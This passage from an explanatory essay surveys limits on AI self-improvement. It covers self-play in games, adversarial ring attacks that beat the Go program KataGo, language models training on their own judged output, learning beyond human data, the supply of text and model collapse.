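All of these gains must end at perfect play, where no move could be improved. In Connect Four, the largest networks that Neumann and Gros trained came within ten Elo points of a perfect solver. Jones's best Hex players matched perfect play on boards up to 9×9, and training for the 9×9 board took less than three hours on one graphics card. How far a program can surpass people therefore depends partly on the game. In Hex, the gap between random and perfect play grew by about 500 Elo points with each added row and column.

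Nobody knows how much stronger Go players can get. In the forum thread *"Indefinite improvement" for AlphaZero-like engines*, lightvector and moha disagreed about how far apart in rating players could be when all of them are within a point of perfect play. lightvector imagined four players who lose an average of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 points per game through small inaccuracies. If the starting position is almost exactly balanced and draws are impossible, the player whose errors add up to less nearly always wins. Each player would then beat the next more than 90% of the time, a lead of over 380 Elo points, though all four are within half a point of perfect play. moha replied that the four would have almost the same rating if they played a wide enough variety of opponents. lightvector didn't claim that Go works like this, only that it is hard to rule out. A program could therefore be very close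 to perfect in points and still have a lot of Elo to gain, or be far from perfect in points and have little Elo left to gain.

A strong program can also fall well short of perfect play for reasons unrelated to network size. Kong and colleagues compared AlphaZero's moves with those of exact solvers. In Connect Four, their standard program matched the solver on 79% of moves, but none of its 60 games was flawless. It typically made its first mistake within the first two moves. They also tested Chomp, in which each move removes a square from a rectangular grid along with everything below it and to its right, and the player who takes the top-left square loses. On a 10×11 board, the program chose a correct move only 47% of the time when one existed.

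The researchers then added the solver's answers to the training data and left the self-play and search unchanged. On the 10×11 Chomp board, the program then made no mistakes in 60 games, and its accuracy from random starting positions rose from 40% to 83%. In Connect Four, the added answers raised agreement only to 85%. The Chomp result suggests that the network could play much better than self-play alone had trained it to. Self-play doesn't always fall this short, since Neumann and Gros's players came close to perfect play in Connect Four, but a plateau in self-play doesn't prove that a network has reached the limit of its design.

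Enlarging the network doesn't always help either. In *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, Neumann and Gros (2024) report that in checkers and the African board game Oware, playing strength rose with network size up to a point and then fell. The Oware agents had not reached perfect play, since different training settings produced higher ratings.

Their explanation starts with how these games end. Players remove pieces until few remain, so many different games finish in the same few positions, which appear often in the training data. The largest networks predicted the results of these late positions better than smaller networks, but predicted early positions worse. In Oware, the largest network first learned the early positions and later partly forgot them. This is a bad tradeoff because a search can easily work out a nearly finished game by itself, but most needs guidance in the opening.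 Forgetting is probably not the full explanation, because removing the late positions from training didn't solve the problem.

### Strategies that beat superhuman programs

A program that plays only itself learns to handle the positions that arise in its own games. To find positions that KataGo had never learned to handle, Wang and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. Training this second program took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The second program won 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting, but it loses to human amateurs.

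The adversary wins by luring KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounding the ring. A competent person would see the danger and save the stones. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until the ring is about to be captured, often until one move before. More search helps, but even with ten million simulations per move, which would take over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo lost 72% of the games.

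People can use the strategy too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned it from the records of these games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program more than 90% of the time without computer assistance. He won even after giving KataGo nine free stones, a head start with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the strategy to beat several other leading programs.

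KataGo still beats professionals who play normally, so the earlier results stand. But the Elo scale assumes that if one player beats a second and the second beats a third, the first should beat the third. That assumption fails here, because the attacking program beats KataGo and KataGo beats professionals, yet amateurs beat the attacking program. A high rating therefore describes performance against the usual opponents, and a player who has one can still make a mistake that a beginner could learn to avoid.

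*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already tried the first, starting a small share of the self-play games from positions where the ring attack was under way. The improved KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker. But the researchers then trained new attackers, one of which won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo used 65,536 simulations per move.

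The second defence alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker to beat KataGo and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo resisted nearly all the earlier attacks, but the last attacker still beat it 42% of the time when KataGo used 65,536 simulations. A separately trained attacker, made with less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% of games when KataGo used 512 simulations. It won only 4% when KataGo used 4,096, so the defence had at least made a low-compute attack much less effective.

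For the third defence, the researchers changed the architecture. They suspected that convolutional networks might have trouble following a large ring because they combine information from small patches of the board. They therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a version of the Transformer that handles images. They estimated that it played at the level of the best humans, but it still lost 78% of its games to an attacker using a ring.

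The weakness appears in several programs and persists across two quite different architectures, so Tseng and colleagues think self-play training is a likely cause. A program explores few unfamiliar positions when its opponent always chooses moves in the same way. Training against a varied population of opponents might work better.

### What makes games favourable

AlphaGo Zero learned without human games, but it had the exact rules of Go. Its search used them to determine which moves were legal and the position after each move, so it could explore thousands of continuations without getting the resulting positions wrong. Its designers also arranged its input as a 19×19 grid and let it treat rotated and reflected boards as equivalent.

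AlphaZero could also use the rules to generate as much training data as its computing budget allowed, without people labeling positions or playing against it. *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* (2026) cites a figure of roughly 1.5 million hours of computation on Google's AI chips for AlphaZero's self-play in Go, which would take one chip about 171 years. Every game started from an empty board, and many lasted more than 250 moves. Researchers have reduced the computation needed by starting some games partway through, which also gives the network more practice in positions it would otherwise seldom see.

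Even with good rules and plenty of games, self-play can be unstable, because each change in the network also changes the opponent and the data. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, treats stability as the main problem. AlphaGo Zero's search helped because it corrected many of the network's errors before they entered the training data.

Finally, every game had a definite winner. A commenter on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* observed that this keeps the network's judgements tied to reality. Even games between players moving at random produce a winner, so there was something to learn from the very first game. A system that breaks up a question and combines its own answers has no such guarantee, because its answers can be consistent with each other and still be wrong. Most practical work is harder still. A medical researcher can't play out 1,600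 versions of a clinical trial before choosing one, and the trial that does go ahead may take years and end without a clear result.

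## Language models trained on their own output

A language model that trains on its own output needs a judge, because a text doesn't show whether it is right the way a finished game of Go shows who won. In each round of self-improvement, the model writes several answers to each question, the judge picks the better ones, and the model trains on those. Only the weights change, as in AlphaGo Zero's loop, so any gain counts even under the strict sense of the question.

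### Sampling, judging and retraining

Suppose a model writes ten answers to the question of what twelve pencils cost at 35 cents each. If somebody already knows that the total is $4.20, an exact checker can compare each answer with it. Similarly, a test suite can check computer programs, and a proof checker can check formal proofs.

Majority voting doesn't require knowing the correct answer. If six of the ten answers are $4.20 and the other four all differ, the six are treated as correct. This works as long as the model's wrong answers tend to differ from one another. If the model usually makes the same mistake, that mistake becomes the majority answer and training makes it more common.

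The model can also grade its own answers, which is useful when they are too long or too varied to compare. These grades are noisy. A Google study, *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026), reduces the noise by having the model grade each answer several times and discarding the answer unless enough of the grades agree.

Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, an early form of the loop, in 2022. *Better, Faster* (Zhong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the model writes one solution to each question, and the researchers retrain the original model on the solutions with the right final answer. This filter still lets in solutions that reach the right answer through a lucky guess or a faulty argument. Without any filtering, repeated training on a model's own output can make the model steadily worse, a failure known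 as model collapse.

### Why a model can learn from itself

It isn't obvious that a model could gain anything from training on its own output when it also judges that output. The data-processing inequality, a basic result in information theory, implies that self-training can't create information the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) answer in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model may contain knowledge that is hard to extract.

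For example, suppose a model solves a problem in two steps, starting with method A 60% of the time and method B 40% of the time. After A, no single continuation has a probability above 30%, so any complete answer that uses A has a probability of at most 0.6 × 0.3, or 18%. After B, one continuation has a probability of 90%, which gives that complete answer a probability of 0.4 × 0.9, or 36%. If the model always takes the most likely next step, it starts with A and misses the most likely complete answer.

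A language model can take extremely long to find the most probable complete answer when there are many steps, but it can easily calculate the probability of an answer already written. It can therefore write many answers, keep the most probable one and train on it, so that it gives that answer immediately next time. Huang and colleagues call this "sharpening". They tested selection with seven models on six tasks, choosing among 50 answers to each question, and it often worked better than taking the most likely step each time. Training on the selected answers then built some of the improvement into the weights.

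Sharpening helps only where the model is more confident in correct answers than in wrong ones. A perfectly sharpened model would still be wrong wherever the original was confidently wrong. The original also has to produce good answers often enough for selection to find them. Huang and colleagues call this coverage. They prove that reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to the scores its answers receive, can partly avoid this requirement by deliberately exploring unusual answers.

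Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, measure how much a model's accuracy changes when a judge filters its answers. They call this change the "generation-verification gap". If 40% of a model's answers to a question are right, and 55% of those the judge approves are right, the gap is 15 points. They also calculate a relative gap, which divides this by the percentage of answers that were wrong before filtering. Here that is 15/60, or 25%.

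They tested several families of open models on school mathematics, with 128 answers to each question. Under nearly every method of judging, the smallest models, with half a billion weights, and Llama-2 7B, with seven billion, had no positive gap. With the better methods of judging, the relative gap grew steadily with the computation used in a model's original training.

The gap also depends on the task. On trivia questions it stayed below one point, even for a 72B model that answered 41% correctly. A model that doesn't know a fact usually can't recognise it either. Checking a filled sudoku grid is much easier than filling one, yet on small puzzles only the 72B model in the Qwen-2 family benefited from filtering, which raised its accuracy from about 9% to 26%. Song and colleagues suspect that the models had seen plenty of marked mathematics during their original training, but few marked sudoku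 grids.

### A model of the loop levelling off

If the gap between judging and answering drives the loop, improvement should slow as the gap closes. Sun, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap*, turn this into equations. Let S be the model's uncertainty about a single answer it writes, and V its uncertainty about the best answer it can select from several. Lower is better for both. Training reduces them at rates that depend on a driving force E:

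dS/dt = −αE and dV/dt = −βE

The force grows with the gap, G = S − V. In the simplest case E is proportional to G, and the gap then shrinks exponentially, by the same fraction in each equal period of training. If the gap starts at G₀, the total improvement in the model's own answers is

G₀ / (1 − β/α)

If judging never improves, β is zero and the model gains exactly the original gap. If judging improves half as fast as answering, the total gain is twice the original gap, the same sum (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) as in Yudkowsky's comparison with a nuclear pile. If judging improved as fast as answering, the gap would never close and the equations would set no limit. Sun and colleagues assume that judging improves more slowly, so the levelling-off follows partly from that assumption.

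The exponential curves fitted the measured uncertainty well over ten rounds of training models with about 4 billion parameters. A model can become more certain of wrong answers, but accuracy also rose in these experiments. One model, Phi-4-mini, went from 30% to 45% on the competition problems it trained on. The equations describe such a run and can be used to estimate where it will end from its first few rounds. They don't explain why α and β have the values they do, so they can't show whether a much larger model would level off at a similar point.

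### Reliable answers and new answers

A rise in accuracy can mean that a model now solves problems it could never solve before, or that it more reliably solves problems it used to solve only sometimes. Researchers distinguish these cases with pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds (pass@100) is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. If training then raises the success rate to 60%, a single attempt becomes thirty times as likely to succeed, but pass@100 rises only to nearly 100%, because the model already usually found the answer within 100 attempts.

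Training can also make an answer harder to reach. If the success rate on another problem falls from 1% to 0.01%, the change would be hard to notice in single attempts, but the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would drop from 63% to 1%.

At high values of k, a model can also succeed by guessing if the judge checks only the final answer. Every answer in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, is a whole number from 0 to 999, so someone guessing at random would be right at least once in 1,024 attempts about 64% of the time. A convincing study therefore has to examine the reasoning or use tasks such as programming, where guessing almost never passes all the tests.

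### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare models before and after reinforcement learning with exact checking. They tested models of 7B to 32B parameters on six sets of mathematics problems, and also ran tests on programming and questions about images. The trained models were clearly better with one attempt, in some cases by nearly 30 points, but the original models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, the original 32B model was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts.

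The original model's successes seem to come mostly from sound reasoning rather than guesswork, though the samples are small. Yue and colleagues read its correct answers to the hardest questions it had solved. They found at least one answer with sound reasoning for 24 of 25 grade-school problems and for five of six AIME problems, leaving aside one unclear AIME case. The trained models' solutions were also ones that the original models might plausibly have written. Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already reach, but narrows the range of problems it can solve. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did widen the range.

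For many purposes the narrowing hardly matters. A person who asks a medical question wants one answer that is likely to be right, not 128 answers that include a right one. Reliability can also let a model complete longer tasks. If a task has 20 independent steps and the model gets each right half the time, it completes the task about once in a million attempts. At 95% per step, it succeeds more than a third of the time. So a loop that only made known steps more reliable could still let a model complete a long task for the first time, although Yue and colleagues didn't see this on their benchmarks.

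*ProRL*, another 2025 study, reached the opposite conclusion about new abilities. According to Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, *ProRL* ran reinforcement learning for thousands of steps on a varied set of tasks. A penalty kept the model close to a reference copy, which the researchers periodically reset so that the model could move further over a long run. Pass@k rose at every value of k. The trained model also solved problems that the original had failed in every attempt, including graph-colouring problems larger than any it had trained on.

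Repeated failure doesn't prove inability, though. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will fail 256 times in a row about 77% of the time. Similarly, Strozzi found that whole classes of task appeared impossible for a model because the test contained only three to five examples of each. With more examples, the model solved 5–38% of them. That weakens any claim based on a few zero scores, but it doesn't explain why *ProRL* found gains at every value of k.

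Strozzi's own experiment avoids several of these difficulties. A 4B model had to write short programs that transform text, such as names and dates, after seeing two examples of the input and output. An interpreter then ran each program on further examples, so there were no grading errors. No larger model took part. After each round, the model trained only on its own programs that had passed. Strozzi tested it on 200 easier and 200 harder tasks.

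| | Easier, 8 attempts | Easier, 64 attempts | Harder, 8 attempts | Harder, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before self-training | 46.0% | 68.0% | 38.0% | 57.5% |
| After two rounds | 53.0% | 61.5% | 46.0% | 52.5% |

The trained model outperformed the starting model with 8 attempts but did worse with 64. Strozzi repeated the process four times, and the starting model did better at 64 attempts every time. He calls this amplification without compounding, because the loop made rare successes common but did not speed up or go beyond what the starting model could do.

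The result is clear but comes from a narrow experiment. The starting model had already had some training on this kind of task, there were only two rounds, and nothing encouraged the model to try unusual programs. *ProRL* trained for far longer with more variety. The two findings are compatible if short loops mostly improve how reliably a model uses abilities it already has, while long, varied loops sometimes add new ones, but nobody has shown this by running both on the same model.

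### Repeated rounds

A single round is weak evidence about iterated self-improvement, and most studies that repeat the loop find that gains shrink quickly. Song and colleagues ran it on Qwen-1.5 models from 7B to 72B, which judged their own answers to grade-school mathematics problems. The generation-verification gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at about the same pace in every size of model. Some of the apparent progress of the 7B and 14B models in the first round came only from better formatting, as they learned to put the answer where the test required it. Pass@k fell at large k, possibly because the models failed to recognise correct answers that they rarely gave.

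Two studies report accuracy for three rounds. Qi and colleagues at Google used logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, and the model judged its own answers. Zhong and colleagues used medical exam questions and grade-school mathematics with known answers. They averaged their figures over the two subjects and over models with 1.5B, 3B and 7B parameters.

| Method | Judge | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
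|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-judged puzzles, 4B | The model | 31.0% | 40.7% | 43.3% | 44.1% |
| STaR | Known answers | 62.5% | 64.3% | 65.1% | 64.8% |
| ReST-EM (several solutions per question) | Known answers | 62.5% | 67.2% | 69.0% | 69.7% |
| HSIR (also learns from rejected solutions) | Known answers | 62.5% | 70.9% | 72.2% | 73.4% |

The third-round result on the puzzles looks weaker than the table suggests. Qi and colleagues tried four settings for how strongly the verdicts had to agree, and the table gives only the best. The other three gave lower third-round accuracy than the best second-round result.

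A model can also get worse at other tasks while its score on the practised task holds steady. Zhong and colleagues trained a 7B model on grade-school mathematics using IRPO, a method that learns from pairs of right and wrong solutions. Its mathematics score stayed at about 91–92% over three rounds, but its score on medical questions, which it had not practised, fell from 53% after the first round to 48% and then 41%. Their own method, HSIR, avoided the decline. HSIR recovers usable reasoning from failed solutions and discards repetitive solutions, which may keep the training data more varied.

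In Strozzi's four runs, the first round added an average of 7.2 points on the easier tasks and the second added 1.9. On the harder tasks, where the model had more room to improve, the averages were 5.1 and 2.8, so a third round might still have helped there.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Task-Centric Theory for Iterative Self-Improvement with Easy-to-Hard Curricula*, offer a reason for this pattern when the judge is exact. A better model gets more answers right, so it has more examples to train on in the next round. The loop feeds itself in this way, but each extra example is worth less than the last. In a simplified form of their result, a model that starts a round with accuracy x and answers n questions will finish the round with an accuracy of at least

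1 − γ − A/√(nx)

Here nx is roughly the number of correct answers available for training, A is a constant, and γ is the small share of questions on which the model does far worse than its average. Suppose γ is 0.05 and A/√n is 0.2. A model that starts at 30% is guaranteed to reach at least 58% after one round, 69% after two and 71% after three, after which the guarantee stops rising. For a model that starts at 4%, the formula gives a negative number, so the model has no guaranteed improvement.

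These are minimum gains under idealised conditions, so a real loop could do better. They show why steady improvement needs tasks of moderate difficulty. If the questions are too hard, the model has too few correct answers to learn from. If they are too easy, the model is already near or above the level the formula guarantees.

Model size also matters, partly because small models are poor judges. On the logic puzzles, a 1B model's accuracy rose by only 0.6 points, from 7.8% to 8.4%, when it judged its own answers, but by 4.7 points with an exact checker. When Qi and colleagues asked the 1B model to revise its work after feedback, it often changed right answers into wrong ones, though a 12B model benefited from the same procedure. The minimum useful size varies, since other studies have found gains from self-judged training at 1.5B and 3B.

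Of these repeated-round studies, only Song and colleagues' tested models above 7B parameters, and none tested the leading models that have recently produced new mathematical results. Larger models are probably better at judging their own work, but Song and colleagues found that the gap closed about as fast at 72B as at 7B, so size alone may not remove the plateau.

### What keeps the loop going

Exact checking made a large difference for the 4B model in the Google study. After two rounds of judging itself, the model scored 43.3% on the logic puzzles. A third round with an exact checker raised its score to 52.6%, whereas a third round with its own verdicts reached 44.1% at best. The gap was much smaller for the 12B model, which scored 52.8% when it used its own feedback to revise its answers and 53.6% with an exact checker.

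That near-tie may not hold for problems whose answers are harder to check. When Qi and colleagues trained the 4B model on 20,000 varied questions in mathematics and science, many without a checkable answer, accuracy on a standard mathematics test rose only from 75.8% to 77.4%. They suspect that the model couldn't tell a sound argument from a merely plausible one, though the different kind of question may also have limited the gain.

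Harder problems can prolong self-improvement if the model trains on easier ones first. Models that trained first on puzzles with two or three people, and then on puzzles with four or five, reached 44.8%, compared with at most 41.1% when the same puzzles were mixed together from the start. Starting with easier puzzles probably reduces the number of wrong verdicts in the early training data. But the order also helped when the checker was exact, so fewer wrong verdicts can't be the whole explanation.

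Reinforcement learning has a more specific reason to avoid problems that are far too hard. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, explain it with a common method that scores each attempt against the other attempts at the same problem:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem, of which two are right and earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, even though problems like this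 would most extend its abilities.

Cai and colleagues tried to get past this with five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first let each model attempt every problem up to 256 times to find problems just within its reach and just beyond it. The model then trained on a teacher's worked solutions to ten problems of each kind, followed by ordinary reinforcement learning on problems of suitable difficulty. After three rounds, average pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than for the original models, compared with 0.5 points lower after ordinary reinforcement learning alone.

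This is the best evidence here that a small model can move past its starting limits, and it took very little teaching. It still isn't pure self-improvement, because the teacher's solutions may have supplied the missing ideas. Two of the three tests were also AIME papers with only 30 problems each, so one problem changes the score by more than three percentage points. And a model that fails a problem 256 times might still solve it with more attempts.

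Sampling more solutions to each question gives a model more chances to find a rare correct answer. In Zhong and colleagues' comparison, ReST-EM, which sampled ten solutions per question, scored almost five points higher after three rounds than STaR, which sampled one. But even the 7B model found no correct solution to more than 500 of the medical questions. HSIR recovered some further examples from failed solutions by cutting each one off where it first reached the right answer and having the model finish there. This method requires a known answer and can't help with questions where no attempt came close.

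Outside data doesn't always help much. Sun and colleagues replaced some of a small model's own selected answers with answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model. On competition mathematics, Phi-4-mini scored an average of 1.2 points higher than with self-training alone, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 3.4 points higher. On grade-school mathematics, Phi-4-mini scored only 0.1 points higher, and Llama-3.2-3B scored 0.8 points lower. DeepSeek-V3 was right about 91% of the time on these easier problems, and the small models already reached nearly 89% without it, so its answers offered little room for improvement.

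### Systems that run the training themselves

By late 2026, AI agents could do much of this work: finding a model's weaknesses, preparing the data, choosing a training method and testing the result. In *ImproveAnyTask*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a system and applied it to Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model with only its initial training on text. Each run was limited to one day on the equivalent of eight specialised chips. The model's scores rose by an average of 17.5 points across 13 tasks. On a programming test, its accuracy rose from 20% to 62%.

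The 4B model had help from other models. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model from Anthropic, diagnosed the errors and directed the training, and models with 27B and 122B parameters wrote training examples and answers. The process still counts as self-improvement under the broad definition of Yang and colleagues, which allows teachers. Most of it would not count under a narrower definition that requires a model to learn from its own work.

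Access to teachers doesn't account for the whole gain. Three competing systems with the same teachers and computing budget gained an average of 5.6, 6.8 and 11.1 points. Better decisions about what to teach evidently mattered, but those decisions also came from large outside models. The average is also taken across 13 separately trained models, each tuned to its own task.

The 4B network gained 42 points in programming with the same architecture and number of weights. Self-training can therefore plateau because good examples are scarce, well before the network runs out of capacity. Similarly, the exact solver's answers improved AlphaZero's play at Chomp.

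One of the failures also supports this. The system tried three times to improve the model's score on a set of graduate-level questions, starting from a version that had already had further training. One attempt used 15,000 examples chosen to be consistent with the model's own answers, and 89% of them repeated what it already got right. All three attempts failed, and the final score was two points lower than at the start. Yao and colleagues suggest that poorly matched data and forgetting were to blame, but they couldn't establish a single cause.

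A longer run, lasting 100 hours, shows that extra time can help, though unevenly. On a test of following instructions, the model's score rose from 67% to 74.5% in the first 24 hours. The next version barely improved, and the one after it was worse. The system then went back to an earlier version, changed its training data and eventually reached 85%. A further round of narrower training lowered the score to 83%.

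Developers can train a small model on a larger model's output. The strongest existing model has no better model to learn from, so its developers must get new training signals from exact checkers, experiments or people.

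## Whether learning from human data limits ability

A language model gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict text that people wrote. A common argument is that a system trained to imitate people can at best match them. Yang and colleagues raise the same concern about learning from human feedback. If the argument holds, AI will stop near the level of the best people, even if its architecture allows greater ability.

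The argument is correct for a perfect imitator. Suppose a model learns chess from the games of several players, in equal shares, and in each position chooses each move as often as they did. Its moves will be as good as theirs are on average, so it can't play better than the best of them. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) proves this, but also shows how easily a model can escape the limit.

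### Combining what many people know

If three independent judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right about 78% of the time. All three are right with a probability of 0.7³, or 34.3%, and exactly two are right with a probability of 3 × 0.7² × 0.3, or 44.1%. With nine such judges, the majority is right about 90% of the time. Voting helps only if the judges make different mistakes, and the same is true when a model votes on its own answers.

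Lowering a language model's temperature, which controls how often it chooses less likely continuations, has an effect similar to this vote. At a temperature of 1, the model is the imitator described above. Near zero, it almost always chooses the most likely continuation, which is roughly the one most people in its training data would have chosen.

Zhang and colleagues tested this with small Transformers of 50 million weights, trained on human games from the chess website Lichess. One model saw only games by players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500. The models saw each game as a string of characters and learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave them the rules or showed them a board. At a temperature near zero, the first two models both reached a rating of about 1500. For the first, that is a lead of nearly 500 points over the best players it had learned from,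 and under the Elo formula such a lead means scoring more than 90% against them. (Lichess uses a related rating system, so the conversion is approximate.)

The gain came mostly from a few positions. Lowering the temperature raised the model's estimated chance of winning by only about two percentage points per position on average, but by much more in some. Weak players often play sensibly until they make a serious mistake, and different players make different mistakes, so the most popular move tends to avoid them.

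The third model did not outperform the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were too alike. They found less variety in the moves of stronger players, though they could measure this only in common positions, mainly in the opening and endgame. They suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that the gap between 1500 and 2000 involves more than random mistakes. Playing better than 1500 may take ideas that 1500 players don't have. They also say that removing errors in this way is not evidence that a model can find solutions beyond human experts.

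*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways to combine sources besides voting. A model can know more than any one person by relying on different people for different subjects, since lawyers, for example, write more about law than cryptographers do. It can also combine facts that no single person had all of. If one writer knows which town a singer was born in and another knows who founded the town, a model that learned from both could name the founder of the singer's birthplace.

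They tested these ideas by training GPT-2, an early language model, on text that simulated experts wrote about an invented world. When each of 100 experts knew 20% of the facts and made independent mistakes about the rest, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. For most facts, most of the experts were wrong, but their wrong answers varied, so the right answer was still the most common. Real experts are much more likely than these simulated ones to share the same misconceptions.

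Human text also records measurements of the world, not just human thought. A chemist can copy a melting point from an instrument, but a model that predicts it without the instrument must have learned something about the substance, and may predict it better than the chemist could.

So an imitator can sometimes exceed its sources. But combining sources probably adds least where the best people already agree, which is also where exceeding them would matter most.

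### The supply of human text

Even if human text sets no fixed ceiling on ability, its supply is limited. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024) estimated the stock of usable public text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is a piece of text averaging about 0.8 English words. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, a twentieth of the central estimate, and the first Llama on 1.4 trillion.

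The forecast was an 80% chance that developers would be using the whole stock of text by some point between 2026 and 2032, if the trends of 2024 continued. The date depends on how much text developers use for a network of a given size. They may train a smaller network on more text than is ideal for its size because it is cheaper to run afterwards. With five times the usual amount of text, the stock would last until 2027, and with a hundred times it would have run out in 2025. In 2022 the same team expected high-quality text to run out by 2024, but it revised that forecast after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages work well and that models can read the same text several times.

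How much several readings are worth is a question that researchers can measure. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula for the amount of fresh text that would be as useful as repeated text:

U + 15U × (1 − e^(−R/15))

Here U is the amount of unique text and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. Four passes (R = 3) are worth about 3.7 times the unique text, so little is lost. Sixteen passes are worth only about 10.5 times the unique text, and no number of passes is worth more than 16 times.

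In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated tokens directly from training runs instead of using a fitted formula. In a second pass over the data, a token was worth 0.87 to 1.02 times as much as a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after about four or five passes when a model had little training for its size, and after about ten when it had a lot. Their models were small, with at most 361 million weights in the main experiment.

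They also found that repeating text too often can leave a model worse than a single pass would have, an effect the earlier formula can't represent. This happened in about a quarter of the runs where they could make the comparison. The best number of passes over the same text fell from about 15 for a network of 127 million weights to four for one of 2 billion. Under one training recipe, a fixed supply of text therefore limits how large a network is worth training, even if the design could grow indefinitely.

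Better training methods can move that limit. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) combined repeated passes over the data with larger networks, regularisation (methods that discourage memorising) and ensembles (groups of separately trained models that pool their predictions). With 200 million tokens, the projected best result needed 5.17 times less data than the baseline. A single model an eighth the size of the ensemble could keep 83% of the ensemble's benefit. However, 200 million tokens is less than a millionth of the estimated stock of text, and nobody knows whether the data saving would be as large at the scale of the leading models.

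### Model collapse

Developers who run short of human text can train models on text from their own models, but this risks model collapse. A normal distribution, or bell curve, shows how collapse works. Suppose adult heights have an average of 170 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. A researcher measures 100 people, fits a bell curve to their heights, draws 100 simulated heights from that curve, and fits a new curve to those. The researcher then keeps repeating the process, discarding the old data each time.

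The simplest way to fit the variance, the square of the standard deviation, is to average the squared distances from the sample's own mean. This slightly underestimates the variance, because a sample lies closer to its own mean than to the true one. With 100 samples, the fitted variance is on average 99% of the true variance. The losses compound, so after 100 rounds the expected variance is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, of the original.

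At 37% of the original variance, the standard deviation is about 6 cm. Roughly one person in 44 in the original population is taller than 190 cm. Even if the average stayed at 170 cm, that proportion would fall to about one in 2,000. In practice the average would also drift, typically by about 8 cm, because each round adds its own sampling error.

Statisticians usually correct the bias by dividing by 99 instead of 100, which keeps the expected variance constant, but the collapse still happens. Each round now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages one, and equal percentage rises and falls don't cancel. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall, for example, leaves 99% of the original variance. After 100 rounds, a typical run would keep only about 36% of its original variance, while a few runs with very large variances keep the average constant. *AI models collapse when trained on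 recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the variance eventually goes to zero even with corrected estimates. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (Xu, He and Cheng, 2025) proves the same for a simpler case with a known true average.

Language models lose rare material in a similar way. Shumailov and colleagues trained a model of 125 million weights on Wikipedia text, had it write a replacement dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Later models were worse at predicting real text and produced more of what the original model already found likely. They also made mistakes that the original would never have made. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, but by the fifth generation the continuation was about something translated into more than 100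 languages.

Losing the unusual parts of the training data matters for exceeding human ability because the best human work is rare. A self-improvement loop that loses them will probably lose the cleverest proofs along with the strangest errors.

### Keeping real data and filtering the rest

The heights example discards all the real data after the first round, as did Shumailov and colleagues' first experiment. When they mixed a random 10% of the original data into each round, performance fell only slightly.

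Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, went further and kept all the earlier data. They trained a series of small language models on children's stories, adding each model's output to the training data. Prediction error stayed level or fell, whereas it rose when each model's output replaced the earlier data. Their mathematical analysis of a simpler kind of model explains the difference. When new data replace old, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulate, the tenth round supplies a tenth of the data and adds a hundredth as much squared error as the first. The total is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65.

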